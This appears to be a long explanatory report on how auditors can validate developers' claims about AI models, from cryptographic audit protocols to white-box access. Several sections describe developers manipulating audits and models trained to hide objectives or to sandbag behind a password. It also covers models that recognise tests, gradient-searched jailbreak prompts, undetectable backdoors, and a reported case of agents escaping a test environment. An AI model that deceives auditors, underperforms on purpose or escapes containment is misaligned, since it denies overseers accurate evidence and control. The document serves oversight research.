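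A developer can state a claim exactly, pass an honest test, and still have measured the wrong thing. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. M's rate of harmful answers to requests about breaking into accounts is a criterion, while safety and intelligence are constructs.

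Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this type in these three sciences. A high score is weaker evidence about specialised science in general, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. Some developers have presented high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, a broader claim that the test largely fails to support.

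Salaudeen and colleagues describe five types of validity, and the claim about M could fail on any of them. The pool may leave out important cases, such as requests that build up over a long conversation (content validity). The raters' verdicts may not agree with those of security specialists (criterion validity). M may have passed by refusing every message that contains the word "password", which shows little about its judgement (construct validity). The result may not hold once M can browse the web (external validity). And if developers train their models to pass this test, people locked out of their own accounts may no longer get help (consequential validity).

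OpenAI and Anthropic have published model specifications, which describe how they intend their models to behave. These contain many testable claims, but often no test of them has been published. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The card discusses actions that destroy data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. Tests may also miss faults that appear only in very long conversations, and users may not notice some violations, such as manipulation.

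Chan therefore wants evidence about developers' procedures as well as their models' behaviour. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt led xAI's model Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. Testing the model before the change could not have predicted these comments. A description of who could edit the prompt might have revealed the weakness. xAI's risk framework of 20 August 2025 still described no measures against such changes.

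Chan is also cautious about scores for how well a model follows its specification. The difference between 95% and 98% may mean little, because two developers can test nominally the same behaviour in different ways, and a low score may reflect a difficult goal rather than a lack of effort. Publishing such scores could make specifications worse, since a developer under pressure to show good results may make its promises vaguer or drop the difficult ones. An auditor can guard against this by comparing each new version of a specification with the last and asking about anything removed.

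### The objection that verification hides its assumptions

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue more broadly that cryptographic and statistical methods for checking developers' claims with limited access share assumptions that nobody has properly examined. Researchers make these assumptions to turn a complicated governance problem into one a computer can handle. Paris and colleagues argue that this leads to systematic fallacies, which dishonest developers can exploit, and that people trust the verification more than they should as a result.

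Couteau and colleagues cite this critique and other work to support the point that a developer can manipulate an evaluation through its choice of data, metrics or training settings. Proving that the evaluation was carried out correctly does not prevent this. For example, a developer might claim that a model approves equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other. A model that approves 2% of the men and 1% of the women satisfies this claim, even though the women are only half as likely to be approved. A cryptographic proof could establish the difference between the rates or their ratio, but not which of these a regulator should care about. The choice of data matters just as much. Luck and colleagues show that a score certified on a fixed set of questions may not hold on new ones.

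The strongest reply is that these are mostly faults in the claims, and that stating a claim formally makes such faults easier to find and fix. An informal audit also depends on somebody's choice of inputs and scoring rule, but its report can leave those choices out, whereas a proof requires someone to write them down first. After finding a gap between the audited questions and new ones, Luck and colleagues wrote a stricter definition, under which a passing result must hold for the whole distribution of inputs up to a small error. They proved that a protocol can meet this definition if the test data is independent of the model and its training data.

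Tamara Paris, the critique's first author, also co-wrote *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, which suggests that the criticism and the technical work are compatible. That paper explains in detail what its certificates do not cover. For example, a robustness certificate covers average performance under a stated set of input changes, but does not guarantee that the model withstands every change.

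This reply is convincing for assumptions that someone has noticed and written down. It is much less help to a hospital manager who reads only the words "independently verified" and not the conditions. It also leaves open who should choose the measure, which Couteau and colleagues treat as a question of values that they cannot answer with their mathematics. Paris and colleagues want verification to combine technical and non-technical methods and to draw on more disciplines. For the claim about M, that could mean asking people who investigate account theft which requests belong in the pool before anyone starts work on a proof.

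## Checking a claim by querying the model

Once a claim is precise enough to test, the simplest way to check it is to ask the model questions and score the answers. The earlier claim was that model M gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 100 requests for help breaking into someone's account. After the developer has stopped changing the model, the auditor draws requests at random from the agreed pool and sends each one in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Raters judge whether each answer is harmful, and the auditor compares the number of harmful answers with a limit chosen in advance.

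The auditor also has to decide what to presume when the evidence is thin. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the presumption stands unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. If 100 requests to M produce no harmful answers, M passes when the auditor presumes that the claim is true. The same result is too weak to overturn a presumption that the claim is false, because a model with a harmful-answer rate of exactly 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of giving 100 clean answers.

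The presumption also affects how much the developer cooperates. The developer has a reason to share as little as possible if the auditor presumes that the claim is true, because more evidence can only hurt it. If the auditor presumes that the claim is false, the developer has to supply enough evidence to support it. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools require "statistically significant" bias audits but don't specify which presumption to use. The 299-request test for M presumes that the claim is false, which seems right when the developer is making the claim.

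### What querying does well

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because they can learn more about the finished model from its own answers than from other kinds of evidence. Two models trained on the same data, or built with the same architecture, can differ in accuracy and in how they treat minority groups, depending on the training settings and the random starting weights.

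An auditor can also reuse a black-box test's requests and scoring rules after the developer changes the model's architecture, provided that the inputs and outputs keep the same form. The auditor can test situations that have not yet come up in use. This kind of testing reveals little about how the developer built the model.

Cen and Alur compare querying an AI system with testing a company's human recruiters. Recruiters who were given sample applications by an auditor could easily hide their real preferences during the test. With an AI system, Cen and Alur write, the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is true only if the auditor's questions go to the same system as everyone else's and the developer doesn't alter the answers. Cen and Alur list manipulation among the problems that need more work.

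### Answers meant only for the auditor

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines audit manipulation as deliberately changing the answers a regulator gets while leaving other users' answers unchanged. The paper notes that regulators currently have to tell a company about an audit in advance. A developer might also recognise an auditor's account, a special audit interface, or unusual requests. It can then send the auditor's requests to a better-behaved model or overwrite some of the answers.

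Outside researchers found errors in data that Meta had given them through a sharing programme. Critics later pointed out that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a study of political polarisation than before it. Neither case proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone, but such discrepancies can make a study's findings wrong even without deceit.

The developer can hide an excessive gap by changing very few answers. In the earlier example of 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, changing two answers would hide one excess percentage point. Godinot and colleagues give the general rule that the developer must change at least (d − ε)·s answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap between the groups' approval rates, ε is the permitted gap, and s is the number of members of the smaller group in the audit set. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belong to the smaller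 group, changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by 2.5 points, which is enough to hide the same excess.

The auditor's main defence is to plant questions whose honest answers it already knows, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. The auditor might have sent the same applications earlier through an ordinary customer account. If the answer in the audit differs, someone has changed something. The probability of catching the developer is

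P = 1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

Here n is the number of questions in the audit set, m is the number of answers the developer has changed, k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that a canary looks like any other question to the developer. Each canary has probability q·m/n of landing on a changed answer, and the developer avoids detection only if none of the k canaries does.

With m = 2, n = 400, k = 20 and q = 1, this gives 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. So an auditor with 20 perfectly disguised canaries will miss the deception nine times out of ten. For an even chance of catching it, the auditor would need about 140 canaries, more than a third of the audit set. Canaries are also harder to use with a language model because its honest answers vary from one run to the next, so the auditor would have to compare rates over many repetitions.

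The auditor has to keep the known answers secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who knows exactly how the auditor will judge its honesty can always appear both fair and honest, as long as some set of answers would satisfy both tests. Suppose the auditor has 100 loan applications with known correct decisions, and will suspect the developer if it gets more than 15 wrong. A developer who has the list can answer those 100 accurately and change its answers to other applications to appear fair. A public benchmark is therefore a poor source of test cases for checking honesty.

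Two other results suggest how hard manipulation is to detect from answers alone. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) concludes that a company using a large, flexible model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the information available to them. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when estimating the gap between two groups, but access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a reported answer belonged to the question asked. The audited models in both tasks were small classifiers, so the comparison may differ for language models.

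Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the developer receives all the audit questions at once and recognises every one. An auditor can make cheating harder by sending the questions one at a time, through accounts that look like ordinary customers'. But a regulator who has announced the audit, or who needs the developer's cooperation, may not be able to do this.

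### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to keep the questions secret even when the developer knows about the audit. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's table without revealing which entry. Their protocol, called R²esPIR, works as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications.
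2. The developer runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a commitment to the table, so that it cannot change the answers later.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the applications at random, adds a few canaries, and retrieves the answers to these alone.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and compares the canaries' answers with the known ones.

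For example, suppose the developer's table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 separately and sends them to the developer. The developer cannot tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0, but this kind of encryption allows some arithmetic on the numbers without decrypting them. The developer multiplies each encrypted number by the matching answer in the table and adds the products. The total is an encryption of 0·1 + 0·0 + 1·1 + 0·1 = 1, which is the third answer, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

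The real protocol arranges the table as a grid to keep the messages short, and the developer does most of the computation in advance. The protocol also lets the auditor check that the answers came from the table the developer committed to. Retrieving one answer from a table of about a million yes-or-no answers takes about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic. A retrieval from an 8-gigabyte table takes 3.6 seconds.

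A larger candidate set helps the auditor because the developer doesn't know which 400 applications the auditor picked. The gap in a random sample can easily be a few points larger than in the whole set, so a developer who reduces the whole-set gap exactly to the limit will fail about half the time. To pass reliably, the developer has to push the gap well below the limit, which means changing more answers. The larger size alone doesn't make cheating easier to detect. With 1,000 applications from each group, hiding one percentage point takes 10 changed answers instead of two, but 10 in 2,000 is the same proportion as 2 in 400, so each canary is no more likely to land on a changed answer.

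Godinot and colleagues calculate a safety margin that is large enough. To pass with probability at least 1 − δ, it is sufficient to bring the gap in the candidate set down to

ε − √(2·ln(4/δ)/s)

where s is again the size of the smaller group in the audit set. With s = 200 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 21 percentage points. Few regulators would permit a gap that large, so the developer could not reach this target even by removing the gap altogether. The formula is cautious, though. It gives a number of changes that would be enough, and a developer willing to run a greater risk of failing could make fewer.

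Godinot and colleagues trained classifiers on three real datasets and measured the gaps between groups. They calculated how many answers a developer would have to change to hide half of each gap, and how often an auditor would notice. The table shows three of their seven settings. In each, the audit set is half the size of the candidate set, and the auditor has 50 canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

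| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden audit set | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set roughly doubles the chance of catching the developer. In all seven settings, the safety margin is larger than the permitted gap, and the figures match a developer who removes the whole gap instead of half of it, which doubles the proportion of changed answers. The method is least effective in cases where the auditor most needs it, such as the hate speech data. There, the gap is under one percentage point and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidate set, so even with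 50 canaries the auditor almost never catches the developer.

The developer knows the candidate set, so it can still cheat by giving fair answers to everything in it and treating other applicants as before. The auditor needs a candidate set that resembles real use, and canaries are still essential, because without them nobody would notice the changed answers. Running the model directly on encrypted questions would remove the need for a candidate set, but Godinot and colleagues think this takes too much computation for most purposes. An honest developer whose model is only just within the limit can also fail the audit because of random sampling.

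### Letting the developer do most of the work

R²esPIR does not reduce the number of answers the auditor has to score, and scoring can be the most expensive part of an audit. The developer has more money and usually more staff than the auditor, and it wants the favourable result. Couteau and colleagues show how the developer can do most of the evaluation without the auditor having to trust it.

The method is an interactive proof of proximity, an exchange in which an auditor with few resources checks whether a claimed figure is close to the truth. The auditor should usually accept an accurate claim and usually reject one that is wrong by more than a stated margin. The method guarantees nothing about claims that are wrong by less than that margin. Formally, "usually" means at least two times in three, and repeating the exchange makes mistakes rarer.

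Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 80% of exam questions correctly, and the auditor wants to reject the claim if the true figure is 76% or less. The difference, g, is 0.04. The developer then has to evaluate about 1/g² = 625 questions and the auditor about 1/g = 25. These counts omit constant factors that would change them considerably.

The auditor draws 625 questions at random and sends them to the developer, which runs the model on all of them and returns a list marking each answer right or wrong. The auditor first checks that about 80% of the answers are marked right. It then picks 25 of the questions at random, runs the model on them itself, scores the answers and compares the scores with the list. The auditor rejects the claim if any score differs from the developer's mark.

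If the true accuracy is 76%, the model will get about 475 of the 625 questions right. To report 500, the developer has to mark 25 wrong answers as right, which is 4% of the list. Each spot check has a 4% chance of finding one of them, so 25 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.96^25, or about 64%. With 74 checks, the probability is 95%. The developer must send the list before learning which questions the auditor will check, because otherwise it could put all the false marks on other questions.

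The constants allow for the chance that a model does unusually well on the sample. A model with 76% accuracy will get at least 78% right in about one in eight samples of 625 questions, and the developer then has to falsify fewer marks. Couteau and colleagues reduce this risk by using a larger sample of 8·ln(2/δ)/g² questions, where δ is the permitted chance of an unrepresentative sample. With δ = 1/6, that is about 12,400 questions. The model's score on the sample will then usually be within one point of its true accuracy, so at most 77%. If the auditor rejects any reported score below 78%, the developer has to falsify at least 1% of the list to pass, and 299 spot checks will catch this 95% of the time.

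By a standard sample-size calculation, an auditor working alone would need about 920 questions to tell 80% from 76%, with a 5% chance of passing the bad model and a 10% chance of failing the good one. At this margin, the protocol saves the auditor about two thirds of the work, but the developer does far more work than the auditor saves. The auditor's saving grows as the margin shrinks. To tell 80% from 79%, the auditor would need about 14,000 evaluations alone, but only about 1,200 with the developer's help.

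The developer doesn't have to send the whole list either. It can send only the total, say 500 right answers, and then the total for each half of the questions. The auditor picks one half at random, the developer gives totals for each half of that, and they continue until one question is left, which the auditor checks. If a total is false, at least one of its two halves must also have a false total, so repeating the whole process enough times will expose a false claim. The saving is trivial for 625 marks but matters for very long lists.

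All of this assumes that the model stays the same throughout and that the auditor's spot checks reach it. Couteau and colleagues state that their framework does not cover a developer who can change the model after seeing the questions. Their protocol catches false marks on a list, but if the developer can also overwrite the answers that the auditor receives during the spot checks, it can make them match the list and the auditor will find nothing.

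### Real populations, rare failures and small groups

If the questions have to come from a real population, such as the questions patients ask a medical chatbot, the auditor must still collect about 1/g² of them itself, but it needs to score only about 1/g.

Suppose a model gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. In one population 80% of the questions are easy, and in another 76% are. A dishonest developer facing the second population can send the same messages an honest developer would send if it faced the first. The auditor can distinguish the populations only through its own sample, so that sample has to be large enough to do this without the developer's help. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of further discussion with the developer changes this. The protocol is still worthwhile if questions take little effort to collect and a lot to score.

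The auditor has less to send and generate if the questions come from a public generator, a program that turns a random number into a question. The auditor sends a short recipe for choosing the random numbers, and the developer generates and evaluates all the questions. The auditor generates only the ones it wants to check.

A generator also lets the developer do its work once for many auditors. If a public random value selects the questions, as in the lottery procedure described earlier, anyone can reconstruct the same audit set and make their own spot checks, as long as the developer cannot predict them. By Couteau and colleagues' formula, testing ten claims takes about 23,900 questions, less than twice the roughly 12,400 needed for one. The developer can reuse the model's answers for all ten, though people may have to score them again for each new rule.

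An auditor needs far fewer than 1/g² samples to check a developer's claim that harmful answers never occur. The 1/g² requirement applies to rates well away from 0% and 100%, where results vary a lot from one sample to the next. If the auditor wants to reject the claim when the rate is above g, they can accept it only if every sampled answer is clean. For 95% confidence, this takes about 3/g samples, which for g = 0.001 is about 3,000 rather than a million. The developer's help makes little difference here, because the auditor's spot checks would also number at least in the thousands.

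This protocol, too, needs more evaluations when the claim is about a small group. Suppose again that one request in twenty is in Welsh, and that the auditor wants to check the model's accuracy in Welsh to within four percentage points. Correct answers in Welsh make up at most 5% of all answers, so a four-point error within the group is only a 0.2-point error overall. With g = 0.002, the auditor needs about 500 evaluations and the developer 250,000, ignoring constant factors. If the generator can produce Welsh requests directly, these numbers fall back to 25 and 625.

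### When the two sides score differently

Rejecting a claim after a single mismatch makes sense for arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong. But when people judge whether an answer is harmful, an honest developer's raters will sometimes disagree with the auditor's, so with enough spot checks this rule would lead the auditor to reject almost every honest claim.

Couteau and colleagues therefore have the auditor count mismatches. Suppose g is 0.04 and the two sides' raters disagree on 1% of answers. An honest developer's list will differ from the auditor's scores in about 1% of spot checks. If the developer is dishonest, rater disagreement can bring the auditor's scores up to one percentage point closer to the false claim, so mismatches may appear in as few as 3% of checks. The auditor sets the limit for mismatches at 2%, halfway between 1% and 3%.

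Telling 1% from 3% takes more checks than finding one false mark. If κ is the average disagreement, the remaining separation is g − 2κ, which is 0.02 here. The developer needs about 1/0.02² = 2,500 evaluations and the auditor about 0.04/0.02² = 100, again ignoring constant factors, both four times as many as when the raters always agree. If the raters disagree on 1.5% of answers, the numbers rise to 10,000 and 400. Above 2%, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can work for yes-or-no scores, however many evaluations either side runs, because the auditor could see the same evidence whether the claim was true or false.

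The auditor needs to know the rate of disagreement beforehand, since the protocol does not measure it. Both sides could estimate it by scoring the same trial batch of answers, though the developer would have an incentive to score the trial more carefully than the audit. The certified accuracy is also the average of the developer's scores. If the developer's raters are lenient on 1% of answers, it can be one percentage point higher than the auditor's raters would have found.

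## Checking a claim by examining the weights

A few lines of algebra on the weights of network B, the earlier toy network, showed that it doubles every whole number except 700. Nobody can do that algebra for a language model with billions of weights. An auditor with white-box access can still search for failures more efficiently, read and change the model's activations, train it further, and look for recognisable structure inside it.

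Casper and colleagues made the standard case for giving auditors access to a model's weights in 2024. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading companies' models had until then relied on queries and a few documents. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that anyone who wants a thorough audit should grant more than black-box access, because an auditor with the weights can run every black-box test and many others. They also argue that auditors should always report what access they had.

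### What the weights make possible

A gradient measures how much an output would change if each number in a calculation changed slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights. An auditor can use them to adjust the input instead, moving it step by step towards one that makes the model fail. This works well on images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text is harder, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The auditor therefore calculates gradients for the numbers that represent each token, uses them to pick promising replacements, tries these, and keeps the best. A 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow about two million single-token changes. A black-box tester has to try them one by one, but an auditor with gradients can roughly rank them all with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model.

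The prompts found by searching with a model's weights often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Attackers who lack a closed model's weights already run this search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. An auditor with the closed model's weights could run the search on that model directly.

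Gradients help a search find a fault only if the fault also affects nearby inputs. If network B accepted fractions, its output would rise by 2 for each unit of input everywhere below 699, as it should, and by 7 between 699 and 700. For a search that started at 300, the gradient would give no information about the spike.

To read activations, auditors often use a probe. They run the model on examples of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest statements, record the activations a at one layer, and fit a simple formula:

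score = w·a + b

Researchers choose a probe's parameters, w and b, so that its score is high for dishonest statements and low for honest ones, then calculate the score for new answers. Casper and colleagues suggest that probes can also provide evidence that queries can't. For example, an auditor may worry that a model panders to users' politics. Queries can reveal examples of pandering, but if the auditor's probes can't detect from the activations whether a user has revealed themselves to be conservative or liberal, that is evidence that the model does not pander in this way at all. It is not proof, because a better probe might succeed.

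Auditors can also change the activations while the model is running. In a method called steering, they subtract the average activations on dishonest examples from the average on honest ones, which gives a list of numbers v, and then add a multiple of v during the forward pass:

a′ = a + α·v

The number α sets the strength of the push. The auditor can also use a gradient search to find the change, which is called a latent-space attack. If no small change to the activations produces a harmful answer, that is more reassuring than failing to find a harmful prompt. But a change that does produce one may not match any text a user could type, so the auditor still has to look for a prompt that produces a harmful answer.

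Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can undo its refusals with a small number of new examples. An auditor can therefore use it to find out what the model could do if a thief or a customer retrained it. With too many examples, though, the auditor may add knowledge the model did not have.

Interpretability tools look for structure that nobody specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of fixed patterns:

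a ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

The list may contain many thousands of patterns d, but only a few of the strengths f are above zero for any one token. A person or another model labels each pattern by reading the passages in which it is active. The logit lens shows which words the model would favour if the calculation stopped at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to describe the first one's activations in ordinary language, so the auditor has to decide how far to trust the oracle.

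### The access that evaluators get

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't say what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and matched them, based on their own reading of the Code, to three standards it mentions.

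| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to versions without safety training; raw reasoning; filters switched on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; control of sampling; log-probabilities; the filters' verdicts | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods; sampling settings | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports |
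| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Release decisions that depend on the result |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

AL1 gives evaluators far more access than customers get. They can switch off the filters and read the raw reasoning, which often lets them tell whether a model is refusing or unable to answer. AL2 adds log-probabilities, which let evaluators estimate how often the model gives a particular answer from fewer samples. Sharing log-probabilities also carries a risk, because researchers have used them to work out details of a closed model's architecture. Developers can reduce the risk at every level by letting evaluators run their tests through a controlled interface or in a secure room.

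Labels for an auditor's level of access, such as "white-box", don't have fixed meanings. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as "grey-box", between black-box and white-box. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know what the auditor could actually do.

Many evaluators have received less than AL1. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had about a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR received a statement that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal test results, rather than the results themselves. Some developers have gone further in particular areas. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes in Britain and the United States several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and known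 weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model. They thought developers could already offer AL2.

Evaluators' access can be narrow even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

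### Hunting for planted behaviours

To find out how much the extra access helps, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether somebody else finds it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, and the one that could only query the model through an interface did not. The experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because every team that had them also had the training data, and only one team had neither. It is still often cited in favour of white-box access.

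A larger comparison was less encouraging about internal tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a simpler method for half of each group and a more thorough one for the rest.

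An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
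|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Agent supplies the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked through inputs and outputs rather than the model's internals, using a second model to write a wide range of prompts. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the simpler training against confession, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the more thorough training. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the more thorough training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat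 by more than 2.1 points.

Some internal tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. Steering towards honesty was harmful, because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow.

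Internal tools helped with some models but not others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations, the sparse autoencoder in 8, an activation oracle in 14, and the two best querying tools in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped, but when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

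These results don't mean that a customer's account is enough, because continuing raw text or writing the user's messages requires control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. All 56 models also had something to find, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often the tools would lead an auditor to report a problem in a model that has none. An auditor of a real model has to consider that there may be nothing wrong with it.

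### Hunting for hidden abilities

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and how confident it was.

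In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. A classification counted as correct if the team was at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that an honest model was.

| Model | What it was | Confidence that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
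|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team was fooled because Cedar imitated a real, weaker model, including its mistakes, so its wrong answers looked natural. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's.

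The probes had given Cedar high scores for deception on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on this. The team had reason to be wary, since the probes also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. The internal evidence was better than the transcripts in this game, but the team could not tell that at the time.

Fine-tuning worked better. The blue team trained a model on one correct worked answer from a test and checked whether its score on the rest of the test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that one example would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose the model.

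But training also improves models that aren't sandbagging. One of these, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, so the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. The size of the gain also doesn't show how much a model was hiding, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Fine-tuning is therefore better for finding out what a model can do than for proving that it was hiding something. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack mostly needs to find out what it can do. If a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the auditor should therefore ask to fine-tune the model before testing it.

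There was only one blue team. Abilities may also be easier to elicit from a model trained to respond to a password than from one that sandbags for some other reason. The red team was forbidden to train its models against the probes, a rule that would not constrain a dishonest developer.

Goyal and colleagues' results on fairness and altered answers came from small classifiers, but they also tested lie detection on four language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. They trained small neural networks to distinguish lies from honest replies, using 100 to 3,000 labelled replies per model. Access to one hidden layer's activations improved detection greatly, and further layers added little. When they tried the detectors on kinds of lie missing from the training examples, more access did not always help. For lie detection, at least, an auditor may not need access to the whole model, but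 does need examples that resemble the lies the model might tell.

### Models that notice the test

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass an audit and still misbehave in use. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed low rates of deception in its tests. The rates might have been low because the model was honest or because it detected that it was being tested.

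A developer can use steering to check whether a model's good results on a safety test depend on recognising the test. It collects the model's activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, calculates the difference, and subtracts that difference from the activations while the model takes the safety test. If the model then misbehaves more often, its good results probably depended partly on recognising the test. The developer should also try subtracting random numbers of the same overall size, because any disturbance to the activations can change what a model does.

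Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes experiments in which researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some cases. An outsider can't repeat this through an ordinary interface, which provides no way to change the model's activations. The outsider can only make the test prompts more realistic and hope that the model doesn't recognise the test. For a claim such as "the model deceives users in fewer than 1% of conversations", the developer therefore has relevant evidence that outsiders can't check.

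In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty produced false confessions, so a model that behaves badly when steered may not do so in normal use.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools may solve many of these problems, but there is also a mathematical limit. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. For example, a company that trains a loan model for a bank could sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few digits of the amount they ask for.

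Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in some models so well that no practical test will find it, even with all the weights and the training data. Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h′ a model from the dishonest one. Let D be any test that reads the whole model, answers "backdoor" or "clean", and runs in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Then the difference

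|Pr[D(h) = "backdoor"] − Pr[D(h′) = "backdoor"]|

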